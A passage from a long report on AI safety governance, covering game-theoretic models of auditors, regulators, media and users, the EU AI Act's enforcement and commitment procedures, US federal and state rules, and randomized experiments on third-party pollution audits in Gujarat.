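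The scheme can weaken if developers get into the habit of being safe under any auditor. A cheap auditor then keeps the whole 1.2 and does better than a good one, so standards slip and some unsafe work returns. The scheme also requires the government to discover unsafe work that its auditors missed, though it hired them partly to find such work. Bova and colleagues accept this and want the government to keep its own capacity to monitor developers. They also concede that large AI companies may plan ahead rather than copy one another. But when they solved the game for players who reason ahead, bounties still failed and the recommended scheme still worked, so that conclusion doesn't depend on imitation.

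### Over-regulation and voluntary pledges

A strict auditor can also do harm. When skipping precautions is nearly harmless, strict auditing slows developers down for almost no benefit, which modelers call over-regulation. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 model by Han and colleagues as showing that over-regulation can keep people from adopting valuable AI.

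Voluntary commitments are one possible solution, as the race above shows. Suppose developers may sign a pledge to take precautions, which binds them only if their rival signs too, and the regulator punishes only those that break it. At a 60 percent chance of disaster, both sign, because each then earns 49 instead of 30. Breaking the pledge would earn a developer 60, so the expected penalty has to exceed 11 to deter it. At a 10 percent chance of disaster, two reckless developers earn 67.5 each, more than they would by signing, so neither signs and the regulator doesn't slow them down.

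The pledge works less well when the risk of disaster is intermediate. At a 30 percent chance of disaster, recklessness earns each developer 52.5, and they still refuse to sign. Developers count only their own losses, so if a disaster also hurt the public, their refusal would leave everyone else worse off. The pledge resembles the commitments a developer can offer the European Commission, but developers make it before any dispute, when they have less reason to sign.

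### Journalists and users as monitors

Correia da Fonseca and colleagues remove the regulator from their model and ask whether the press could do its job. Users can always adopt a developer's AI system, never adopt it, follow a free outlet that guesses whether the developer is safe, or pay to follow a careful outlet that judges developers correctly with probability q. Suppose every user follows the careful outlet, adoption is worth 4 to a developer, and safety costs the developer 1. A safe developer then earns 4q - 1 and an unsafe one earns 4(1 - q), so safe development is more profitable only if the outlet is right more than 62.5 percent of the time.

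In the simulations, the press leads to safe products and wide adoption in some settings. Cooperation collapses if reporting is too unreliable, or if either reporting or safety costs too much, and more expensive reporting has to be more accurate. Success also creates a problem for the press, as it does for regulators. Once all developers are safe, users who pay for the careful outlet do worse than users who adopt everything, because they bear the cost and sometimes heed a false alarm.

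One of their real examples is close to a safety dispute. Vox reported in 2024 that OpenAI's contracts stopped departing employees from disparaging the company, and OpenAI removed the clauses without a regulator ordering it to. The model assumes the careful outlet is equally accurate about every developer, but Vox had a document to work from, and a reporter would have had little chance of finding Merrow's January test results.

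Users may also stop checking for themselves. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines trust as checking less often, which researchers can observe. Its trusting user checks a developer every round until it has behaved safely a set number of times in a row, then uses the system without checking it, apart from occasional spot checks. If a spot check finds unsafe behavior, the user goes back to checking every round. Over 20 rounds with a developer that always behaves safely, a user who checks the first three rounds and then has a 10 percent chance of checking each later round makes about 4.7 checks instead of 20.

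Whether developers stay safe depends on the share of users who check at all. Suppose again that adoption is worth 4 and safety costs 1, so a safe developer earns 3 a round. An unsafe developer earns 4 every round from a user who never checks, but a user who checks brings in 4 in the first round and nothing in the other 19. Without a fine, being unsafe is more profitable once about 74 percent of users have stopped checking. If the fine exceeds the cost of safety, being unsafe is never more profitable as long as users are still adopting.

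Bashir and colleagues find three lasting outcomes: unsafe systems that nobody adopts, unsafe systems that almost everybody adopts, and safe systems in wide use. Safe systems become widely used when the penalty for unsafe ones exceeds the cost of safety and checking is easy enough for users to do it at least occasionally. Regulators also have to decide how much to check a developer with a good record. Scholz's model treats lighter supervision as a reward that keeps firms cooperative, but the danger is that supervision falls to zero.

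However, each developer in this model is either safe in every round or unsafe in every round. None can behave well for three rounds to earn the user's trust and then cut corners. The model therefore leaves out the obvious way to exploit a user who has stopped checking, and probably understates the risk of trusting early.

A developer could also build the check into the AI system. *The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) models a system that audits its own actions for harm and competes for users with one that only seeks their approval. In the model, whether the self-audit prevents harm to the community depends on whether it measures what the community cares about. Once the self-auditing system dominates, people don't switch back even if it measures the wrong things.

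### One audit in numbers

In the game models so far, a developer is either safe or unsafe. Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, let the developer choose how far to comply. European law allows people to have their personal data deleted, but an AI model trained on the data retains traces of it. Machine unlearning is a set of methods for removing these traces without retraining the model from scratch. Unlearning makes the model worse, and outsiders can't easily tell how well the developer has done it.

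The developer chooses a deletion level ε, where 0 means no trace is left and higher values mean less thorough deletion. The auditor runs m tests and fails the developer if any of them finds a trace. The developer's chance of failing is 1 - e^(-mε). At ε = 0.2, the developer fails 18 percent of the time with one test and 63 percent of the time with five.

Suppose the developer must delete 5 percent of its training data. With the paper's settings, this costs it 5/ε in lost model quality. If it fails the audit, it pays a fine and has to redo the deletion at ε = 0.1, which brings its quality loss up to 50. With a fine of 10 and an average of 3.5 tests, its options look like this:

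| Deletion level ε | Quality lost | Chance of failing | Extra cost of failing | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 30% | 10 | 53.0 |
| 0.2 | 25 | 50% | 35 | 42.6 |
| 0.4 | 12.5 | 75% | 47.5 | 48.3 |

The developer's best response is about 0.2. It knowingly does a mediocre job and accepts an even chance of failing the audit. The auditor, who keeps the fine and pays 1 per test, does best with ln(10 × 0.2)/0.2, or about 3.5 tests, against a developer at that level. Neither side can gain by changing its choice alone, so this is the game's equilibrium. Higher fines move it:

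| Fine | Tests | Deletion level ε | Chance of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.5 | 0.20 | 50% |
| 20 | 7.4 | 0.14 | 64% |
| 30 | 10.8 | 0.11 | 71% |

Each increase in the fine improves deletion by less than the one before. The chance of failing rises even though the developer does better work, because higher fines pay for more tests. In the first table, even a developer that deletes to 0.1, the level the auditor would order, fails 30 percent of the time. A real company would contest that result, but the game doesn't include a way to contest it.

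The auditor's motive matters more than the size of the fine. Lin and colleagues assume that the auditor values both better deletion and the fine revenue left after paying for tests. If it keeps the number of tests secret, that number can't influence the developer's choice, so the auditor tests only for the money. An auditor that didn't keep the fines, as most regulators don't, would then have no reason to test. If the auditor announces the number in advance, the developer responds to it, so testing can also improve deletion. The auditor is always better off announcing, but if it cares mostly about money, it will announce fewer tests and the developer will delete less thoroughly.

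Lin and colleagues also find that when fines are high and developers have a lot to delete, the auditor should test less as deletion requests increase, because sloppier work is easier to catch. They see a parallel in China, which has steep fines and in 2025 reduced the required frequency of some audits. Two jurisdictions that differ in many other ways can't show that the model is right. The model's cost figures come from a small classifier of handwritten digits trained on 1,000 images, and Lin and colleagues claim only that the curve has the right shape.

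Regulators cannot enforce some rules through test results and incentives alone. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) study a regulator that sees only a system's outputs. The regulator charges developers an entry fee and offers licences whose value depends on test results, aiming to let only compliant developers earn the fee back. They prove that such a scheme can keep out every non-compliant developer and admit every compliant one only if any random mixture of non-compliant systems is also non-compliant.

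Many sensible rules fail that condition. Suppose Merrow's filter must block 75 percent of dangerous questions in both Finnish and Hungarian. One version blocks 95 percent in Finnish and 65 percent in Hungarian, and another does the reverse. Each breaks the rule on its own. If Merrow assigns each question to one of the two versions at random, it blocks 80 percent in each language and passes without improving either version. A regulator can tighten the rule to exclude such mixtures, but it will then also reject some developers that comply with the original rule.

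### Language models as players

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues had large language models play the game of users, developers and regulators. They described the payoffs in a prompt, assigned each role to a separate copy of the same model, and ran the game for either one round or ten without letting the players communicate. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral.

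The remedy that had worked best in theory, letting users make their trust depend on the regulator's reputation, had opposite effects in the two models. In single games, it made GPT-4o's players more trusting and more compliant. Mistral's players moved to no trust, unsafe development and no enforcement, even when the cost of enforcing was low. Without that option, Mistral's players tended to cooperate, while GPT-4o's users mostly refused to adopt AI. Over ten rounds, GPT-4o's developers and regulators started out cooperative and became less so, whereas cooperation among Mistral's players fell and then recovered. When the researchers gave players personalities, such as a cautious user or a strict regulator, the games in both models mostly ended with no trust and no compliance.

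This is weak evidence about firms, because a language model picking an option in a prompt has no shareholders, lawyers or money to lose. If the choice of model reverses the result, the result is evidence about the model. Buscemi and colleagues hypothesize that the players' choices reflect opinions about regulators in the training data. GPT-4o is also several generations old, and newer models might play differently. The experiment is more relevant to agencies or companies that plan to let AI agents help draft rules, and the researchers warn against automating governance.

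### Penalties without bargaining

None of these games includes negotiation. When a regulator or auditor catches a developer, the penalty follows automatically, and nobody offers a deal, disputes the evidence or appeals. The models are therefore more useful for studying monitoring, and when users should trust a system, than for studying whether a dispute ends in a settlement or an order. "Trust" in these models mostly means a user's willingness to adopt a product rather than an official's willingness to believe a developer.

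The model by Alalawi and colleagues does not include settlements. A crude way to add them is to assume that regulators settle every case, which lowers the developer's penalty from 1.5 to 0.8 and removes the regulator's loss of 0.5 from imposing it. With the reward at 2 and all users adopting, enforcement is then worthwhile for regulators when more than a quarter of developers are unsafe, instead of a third. But safety is worthwhile for developers only when more than 62.5 percent of regulators enforce, instead of a third. Settlements remove the regulator's loss but also weaken the threat to developers, and which effect is larger depends on how much they reduce the penalty.

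Nobody has measured that discount or most of the other quantities in these models. The modelers choose the values, and their choices can determine the result. In the three-group model, conditional trust works when enforcement costs 0.5 and mostly fails when it costs 5, but no study has yet estimated this cost for a real AI regulator. The method is also better suited to large groups whose members copy each other. Bova and colleagues assume 50 developers and 50 auditors, but only a handful of companies build the most powerful models, and the AI Office has no peer in the EU to copy.

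When monitors' income depends on the violations they find, successful deterrence removes that income and monitoring declines. This finding is less sensitive to the models' numbers because it follows from the structure of the payoffs. It appears in both the three-group model and the model of bounties for auditors, but these are not independent confirmations. The Anh Han of Teesside University co-wrote both papers, as well as the work on media, on users who stop checking and on language models. An independent test would have to compare real auditors under different pay systems.

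## What the law allows each side to do

In the game models, a penalty follows automatically once a regulator catches a developer. Under real laws, officials and developers first make a series of choices, each with legal consequences. Legal texts are therefore good evidence of what the two sides can threaten and what they risk by talking, but weak evidence of how they behave, especially in Europe, where the powers are new. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models only since August 2, 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The procedural regulation took effect on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, and the first formal requests for information went out on August 29.

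### Requests for information

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission request the documents that the Act already requires developers to write, and any other information it needs to check compliance. The developer must supply what the Commission requests. Its lawyers may send the answer, but the developer remains responsible if the answer is wrong or incomplete. A panel of independent scientists that advises the AI Office can also prompt a request.

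Keeping few records gives a developer little protection. The Act places extra duties on developers of models with systemic risk (roughly the most capable models), including running and documenting adversarial tests. Merrow could still leave Finnish out of its tests, but it would have to explain the gap in its records.

The Act lets developers decline a request under a neighbouring set of rules, so some may think they can decline one here too. The European Commission's *Article 75*, as the EU amended it in July 2026, makes the AI Office solely responsible for most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, such as a chatbot Merrow sells under its own name. It also covers AI systems in the largest online platforms and search engines. Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* dates these powers to August 2 as well.

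For these systems, the AI Office can ask for information by "simple request" or by decision. Under the amendment, as published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, a developer does not have to answer a simple request, but any information it gives must be correct and not misleading. It must answer a request made by decision, though it can challenge the decision in the Court of Justice. EU competition law has long made the same distinction. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* reported during the negotiations that the member states had exempted companies from answering simple requests but exposed them to fines for distorted data.

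| Request | Must the developer answer? | Maximum fine for a misleading answer | Maximum fine for silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a model (Article 91) | Yes | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| About a system, simple request | No | 1% of turnover or €7.5 million | None |
| About a system, by decision | Yes | 1% of turnover or €7.5 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million, plus daily penalties |

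In each case the higher figure applies. Article 99, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, sets the lower ceiling for misleading answers about systems. A developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million for a false answer about its model and up to €200 million for one about its chatbot.

Suppose the AI Office sends Merrow a simple request for its chatbot's failure rates in each language. Merrow can lawfully say nothing. It can also answer fully, or give only the English figure and say that the others are missing. A partial answer risks a fine because the article on penalties covers incomplete answers to any request, although the warning that accompanies a simple request mentions fines only for incorrect or misleading information. A careful lawyer would advise Merrow to answer fully or not at all. Saying nothing gains it some time, though the AI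 Office can follow up with a decision and will probably wonder why Merrow kept quiet.

### Access to the model

If the documents don't show whether a developer has complied, the AI Office can test the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* requires it to consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states, before doing so. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel. Before officials get access to the model, they may hold a structured dialogue about the developer's internal tests and safeguards, which would give Merrow another chance to explain itself.

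Under the European Commission's implementing regulation, this access can include source code, the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), the servers that run it, and the ability to change the system's state during a test. Officials can have every level of access that the developer's own employees have. They can also make the developer switch off any logging that would show what the officials did.

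Switching off the logs makes an audit more credible, because a developer that could watch the tests might patch only the questions officials asked and leave the rest of the filter unchanged. But without the logs, Merrow will also find it harder to reproduce a result it disputes. Its outside experts can look through the file only after the Commission sends its preliminary findings, and by then both sides may be attached to their own estimates.

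When the Commission appoints independent experts, it must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources they share with developers, as well as their contracts with them. The experts must declare their interests and keep what they learn confidential. Merrow can object to an expert, but a company's objection ends the appointment only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the criteria. These rules give the Commission good reason to trust its experts, but they are less likely to persuade the developer, which can neither choose nor veto them. An unfavorable result may therefore only make the dispute harder to settle.

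When a high-risk AI system under the AI Office's supervision needs an outside check before sale, the amendment instead has the Commission delegate the check to licensed private testers, known as notified bodies. The developer pays the tester directly, but the tester acts on the Commission's behalf, and the Commission can immediately withdraw the work from a tester that does it badly. This resembles the pay scheme that Bova and colleagues recommended, but the threat is weaker because the tester loses future work without having to return its fee.

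### Commitments and how final they are

Article 93 lets the European Commission request that a developer meet its basic duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These requests are compulsory too, since the Commission can fine a developer that doesn't comply. Before it can make Merrow repair its filter, however, the Commission must carry out an evaluation that raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The evaluation takes officials time and gives outsiders access to Merrow's model. Both sides can avoid this if Merrow offers the repair during a structured dialogue, so the condition widens the range of terms they would both accept.

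Under Article 93, the Commission can make a developer's commitments binding only if the developer's model has systemic risk and the commitments are meant to reduce a systemic risk. Merrow's filter against questions about chemical weapons would probably qualify, but a promise to supply a missing summary of training data would not. The companies that received requests about these summaries in August can comply, argue or wait for a fine, but they cannot settle through binding commitments.

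A deal about a model is also harder to enforce than it looks, because Article 101 doesn't list breaking a commitment among the conduct that the Commission can fine. The Commission could argue that breaking one is itself a breach of the Act. Otherwise it has to reopen the case and prove the original fault, which the deal was supposed to make unnecessary. The FTC, by contrast, can seek penalties for breaking a consent order without proving the original fault.

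For AI systems, the amendment on EUR-Lex closes the gap. A developer can offer commitments about any breach, and the AI Office can fine it up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million for breaking them. The AI Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily income or turnover. On a turnover of €20 billion, that is about €2.7 million a day, and after 219 days the total would pass the largest ordinary fine. If the AI Office rejects commitments as inadequate, it must explain why. Its preliminary findings must also set out the measures it has in mind, so the developer knows roughly what an acceptable offer would contain.

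Developers give up more in a settlement if they expect it to last. The Commission can reopen a closed case about a model if the developer breaks its commitments. The implementing regulation also allows this if the measures don't work or if the decision relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The Commission could therefore reopen Merrow's case years after a deal if the company's story about an isolated bug proved misleading. This is good for honest developers, since the Commission can believe them more readily when it can undo a deal based on a lie. But the Commission can also reopen a case because the risks from the model have changed significantly. Merrow could keep every promise and still face a new case because users had found a new way to misuse the model, so it has a reason to concede less in the first negotiation.

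When a complaint from a company that builds on the model starts a case, the Commission must let that company comment before closing it. The tutoring firm that reported Merrow's filter could comment but not block the closure. This is a small step towards the role for outsiders that Ayres and Braithwaite proposed.

### Deadlines and urgent measures

Delay is of limited use to developers. An invitation to a structured dialogue restarts the five-year limit on fines, just as a formal request does, so officials can talk first without using up the time they have to impose a fine. Merrow can ask for more than the minimum 21 days to answer preliminary findings, but it has to give reasons before the deadline expires. The Commission may ignore late submissions.

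Interim measures put much more pressure on a developer. If the European Commission kept Merrow's model off the market, Merrow would lose sales every day while it argued, and so be more willing to accept strict terms. The implementing regulation cites two articles of the AI Act as its basis, on evaluations and on proceedings that lead to fines, and neither mentions interim measures. A developer facing a ban could therefore argue that the Commission gave itself a power that legislators hadn't granted. The Commission could reply that legislators who allowed it to withdraw a dangerous model must also have meant it to act in time.

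### Fines and credit for coming forward

The European Commission can fine a model's developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed sum is higher for companies with a turnover below €500 million, so one with a turnover of €100 million could in principle be fined 15 percent of it. The Commission also has to show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. Merrow's January results would make that easy, but a developer that had tested carefully and missed the fault might have a defence.

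When setting a fine, the Commission considers the nature, gravity and duration of the breach and whether the fine is proportionate. It also considers the developer's binding commitments and any promises it made in a code of practice. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes the code for general-purpose models as voluntary, but the Commission accepts it as an adequate way to show compliance. Signing the code before any dispute may therefore earn a developer a lower fine. However, Article 101 doesn't specify whether these promises raise or lower the fine, and a developer that signed the code and ignored it is unlikely to receive leniency.

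Article 101 doesn't mention self-disclosure, but Article 99, which covers AI systems, does. Its factors for setting a fine include whether the developer cooperated with the authorities and whether it reported the breach itself. The AI Office must use the same list for AI systems. Merrow can therefore cite an explicit reason for leniency if it reports a fault in its chatbot, but has to rely on the Commission's general discretion if it reports the same fault in the underlying model. Neither article sets a percentage reduction for self-reporting, so Merrow can't weigh the fine it would still pay against its chance of being found out.

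Article 55 of the Act, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident as one that causes actual harm, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breakdown of critical infrastructure. Merrow's testers got past the filter, but nobody was hurt, so the January results would probably not count as a serious incident. The duty therefore covers few of the near misses that regulators could learn from before an accident.

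If the European Commission uses documents in a case against a developer, that developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read them in full. Anyone who volunteered the documents, including another developer, is taken to have agreed to this. The lawyers and experts can use them only in that case or related court proceedings. A rival that had found Merrow's Finnish fault might hesitate to hand over its test methods on these terms, even though doing so would help the Commission.

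Fines on AI systems go into the EU budget, so the AI Office doesn't profit from them, but it can reclaim the full cost of supervision and enforcement from a developer that broke the rules. Using the earlier figures for Merrow's dispute, if the regulator recovered its €5 million in costs whenever it won, the whole settlement range would move up by €3 million. Recovering costs would also make the AI Office a little less willing to drop a strong case just because it was expensive.

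### The United States and the value of a second offence

Unlike the European Commission with an Article 91 request, the FTC cannot fine a company for ignoring a civil investigative demand. The company can ask the commissioners to narrow or cancel the demand. If it still refuses to answer, the FTC must ask a federal court to order it to comply, and the company can be punished only if it disobeys that order. The FTC sometimes sends an access letter first, which works much like a simple request in the EU. Answering is voluntary, but knowingly lying to the agency about a material fact is a federal crime.

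The FTC's first penalty is also light, because it generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that the agency can't use its power to seek injunctions to get refunds for consumers. It can still seek refunds through a longer process, but only for conduct that a reasonable person would have known was dishonest or fraudulent. If Merrow's false failure rate is its first offence, the FTC can mainly threaten it with an order, legal bills and bad publicity.

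A consent order gives the FTC most of what it would win at trial and spares both sides the trial, so they have a good deal of room to settle. The threat to the developer grows once the order is final, because a court can then impose up to $53,088 for each violation (the 2025 rate), and each day of a continuing failure counts separately. If Merrow left a wrong Hungarian figure in its report for 100 days, the failure could cost it up to about $5.3 million. FTC orders on privacy and data security commonly last 20 years, so a developer that expects frequent product changes has more reason to fight over the order's wording than over the money.

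Those orders usually also require outside assessments every two years. The company hires and pays the assessor, and recent orders let the FTC approve the choice. An assessor both sides have accepted is more useful in a later dispute than one either side picked alone. But the assessor checks only the practices the order covers, so a privacy order would not have led anyone to test a chemical weapons filter in Finnish.

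US law also partly protects companies that share information with regulators. The FTC Act exempts documents from public records requests if a company provides them in a law enforcement investigation, either under compulsion or voluntarily in place of it. Federal courts generally don't admit settlement offers, or statements made while negotiating them, as proof of liability, but they make an exception in criminal cases when the talks were with a regulator. The FTC can still use the facts it learns to find other evidence, and the FTC Act doesn't guarantee lower penalties for companies that report their own violations.

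### State laws and outside auditors

State laws apply to developers before anything has gone wrong. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to the appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The reports are exempt from public records requests, so developers risk less by being candid, although the office can share the reports with other agencies. The law also protects employees responsible for safety who report serious dangers, and developers have less to gain from concealing problems if employees are more likely to report them.

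Under SB 53, the California attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law defines a large developer as one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so a single fine is less than 0.2 percent of such a company's yearly revenue. If a trial would cost the two sides at least $1 million between them, a dispute over one fine should settle however much they disagree about the odds. Companies are more likely to go to court because a finding against them could hurt their reputation or help private lawsuits against them. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Merrow could have relied on that exception in December, but not after its own testers had shown that the published figure was wrong.

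New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. With this short deadline, officials get information sooner but developers have less time to investigate, so first reports will contain more mistakes. If regulators treated every correction as evidence of concealment, they would encourage developers to write as little as possible. The higher fines for later violations resemble the FTC's approach, in which a developer's record increases its next penalty.

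Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires annual outside audits, but Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. When audits are required every year, a developer can no longer avoid bad news by choosing not to look for it, which is one of the problems in the economic theory. A regulator also learns less from the fact that a developer was audited, since every developer is. The audit's value in a dispute then depends on who chooses the auditor, how much access the auditor gets, and whether the developer can replace an auditor that finds too many problems.

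California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney proposed it in 2025, would have the state license private organisations to certify AI models. A developer that passed an audit could use its certificate as a defence if sued for injury or property damage. That gives developers a strong reason to show their records to auditors before a dispute. It also gives them a reason to choose the most lenient certifier, and certifiers would compete for their business. The certificate would help the developer in court even if the audit had missed the fault that caused the accident, so injured people would have less bargaining power.

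A developer can't be sure that any of these state threats will last. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order didn't repeal any state laws, but a developer that expects a judge to strike down a law will offer less to settle a case under it.

### Tests and promises without legal force

A developer that lets the UK AI Security Institute test a model takes a smaller legal risk than one that opens its servers to the European Commission, so it may speak more freely. If the institute finds a serious fault, it can tell the developer and advise the government, but it can't bring a case or settle one. The developer can also end the arrangement or send an older model, which makes a clean result hard to interpret because nobody outside knows what the developer held back.

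Other British authorities do have powers. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, can require a company to undergo an audit and fine it up to £17.5 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover. But it deals with personal data, and Merrow's faulty filter involves none.

US President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it morally binding.

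The accord could still matter in a dispute. If a developer advertises that it follows the accord and doesn't, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive, as it has done with companies that broke their own privacy policies. A careful developer can avoid this by promising little in public. The accord's most useful term for settling disputes is the one on external auditors, but a company will find it hard to convince a suspicious regulator with findings from an auditor it hires, pays and can dismiss.

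### Bargaining with several authorities at once

The powers of the main bodies differ most in what happens when a developer refuses to cooperate:

| Body | What it can compel | Largest penalties | Binding negotiated end |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office and Commission, models | Documents, answers, access to the model | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Commitments, for systemic risks only |
| EU AI Office, systems under its supervision | The same, plus inspections of premises | 3% or €15 million, 7% or €35 million for banned practices, and daily penalties | Commitments, for any breach |
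| FTC | Documents, answers and testimony, with a court's help | Generally no fine for a first deceptive claim, then up to $53,088 per breach of an order | Consent order |
| California attorney general, under SB 53 | Documents and testimony, by subpoena | $1 million per violation | Settlement that a court approves |
| New York attorney general, under the RAISE Act | Documents and testimony, by subpoena | $1 million, then $3 million | Settlement that a court approves |
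| UK AI Security Institute | Nothing | None | None |
| White House accord | Nothing | None | None |

EU officials have stronger inspection powers over AI systems than over models. In cases about systems, they can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with help from the police if the company resists. The articles on models give them no such power. If Merrow sells both a model and a chatbot built on it, the AI Office could search its offices over the chatbot but would have to ask for documents about the model. The office may use what it collects in cases about systems only for the purposes of the AI Act, so it could not use the same papers in a tax case, for example.

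A developer will give up more to settle a dispute if one agreement ends it everywhere. The EU's amended rules come close to this for AI systems that developers build on their own models, because only the AI Office can enforce the AI Act against those systems, with exceptions such as AI in critical infrastructure. National authorities can ask the AI Office to act on a suspected breach, and the European Commission's text gives it four months to tell them whether it will, or why not. That makes it harder for the office to let a friendly company's case quietly lapse. If a national authority can't finish a case about a high-risk system without information about the underlying model, the office must supply what is relevant within 30 days.

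In the United States, an agreement with the FTC does not generally prevent a state attorney general from suing under state law over the same conduct, and no agreement with either one stops private lawsuits. Merrow might accept the FTC's terms and then find that Illinois and New York want more, and that they have used what it told the FTC to build their cases. A developer in that position has reason to hold back its best offer until enough of the authorities have joined the negotiations. This is slower but may be the only way to end the dispute.

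## Experiments on audits, inspections and fines

Legal texts show what a regulator can do to a developer, but not how the developer will react. Comparing past cases can mislead, because regulators choose whom to inspect. Suppose a factory normally has four injuries a year but has eight in an unlucky year, which prompts an inspection. The next year it has four again. The inspection seems to have halved the injuries, though the factory only went back to normal. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014), which concerns a trial of American workplace inspections, reports that such comparisons can be highly inaccurate even after statistical adjustment.

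Experiments assign audits, inspections or fines at random, so any other differences between the groups are due to chance. The experiments most relevant to safety disputes took place in factories, other workplaces and day-care centers, and their results apply to AI developers only by analogy.

### Who hires the auditor

The Indian state of Gujarat has required private pollution audits since 1996, when its High Court introduced them because government inspections were failing. Factories hired and paid their own auditors. The court limited each audit team to 15 plants a year and each audit firm to three consecutive years at the same plant, and it let the regulator decertify dishonest auditors. Despite these safeguards, the system worked badly. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000, so auditors probably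 skipped many of the measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, changed this system for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants over two years. Instead of letting those plants choose their auditors, the researchers assigned each plant one at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a random fifth of the auditors' measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, giving 52,500 rupees per plant to the half of the auditors whose readings were closest to the engineers' and 35,000 to the least accurate quarter.

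The engineers also took measurements at plants under the old system. They found illegal levels of airborne particles at 59 percent of plants, while the auditors reported them at 7 percent. The auditors placed 73 percent of plants just below the limit (between 75 and 100 percent of it), compared with 19 percent in the engineers' measurements. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

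The reform cut these false readings by about 80 percent. The improvement didn't come from attracting better auditors, because firms that audited both groups of plants at the same time reported more pollution at the reformed ones. Some false reporting continued at the reformed plants, where auditors still put 39 percent of the particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14 percent for the engineers.

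About six months after the last audits, pollution was also lower at plants with reformed audits, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this gap, and capping their readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, while the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator's penalties, because an honest report was likely to bring a severe penalty only for the worst polluters. A plant slightly over the limit received a closure warning or lost its electricity in fewer than 10 percent of cases, but a plant at more than ten times the limit did in over 70 percent.

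The same would probably be true of Merrow. The regulator would learn more from a truthful audit of its filter, but the audit would lead Merrow to repair the filter only if Merrow expected a bad result to cost more than the repair.

The experiment tested the reform as a package, so it can't separate the effects of the parts. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others. Auditors can take higher pay without reporting more accurately if nobody checks their work. Checks do little while lenient auditors still win more clients. An assigned auditor will skimp on measurements if the fee doesn't cover them. There is some evidence that the accuracy bonus had a separate effect, because reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. But every reformed plant's auditor became eligible at the same time, so something else could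 have caused the jump.

In Bova and colleagues' model, paying auditors a bounty for each violation failed because good auditing left no violations to catch. Gujarat's bonus instead rewarded accuracy, which an auditor can achieve whether a plant is clean or dirty.

FTC privacy orders and the White House accord resemble Gujarat's old audit system more than its reformed one, because the company hires and pays whoever checks it. California's SB 813 would have licensed private certifiers, but Gujarat's auditors were already licensed when they were making up readings. Illinois will face the same problem when its yearly audits begin, unless someone other than the developer controls the auditor's pay or checks the results. The European Commission's system of appointing experts is closer to Gujarat's reformed one, though the Commission would also need to repeat some of the experts' tests to match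 it.

An auditor's independence gives the regulator a reason to believe the audit, but it may not persuade the company. Duflo and colleagues measured plants' emissions but not the plants' opinions of their auditors. A plant could have cut its emissions without trusting its auditor, as long as it expected the regulator to trust the audit. In a settlement, though, it also matters whether the company believes the audit.

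The reform cost about $1,300 per plant, and the researchers tentatively estimated its benefits at $7,300. They warn that the trial lasted only two years and that the engineers might eventually have started colluding with the auditors they checked.

### More inspections, and better aimed ones

The same researchers also tested whether more inspections by the Gujarat regulator would improve results. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) had the regulator double its inspection rate for a group of plants and assign the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. Their 2014 working paper with the same title reported that these plants were more than twice as likely to be inspected and cited, but that the regulator found no additional extreme polluters.

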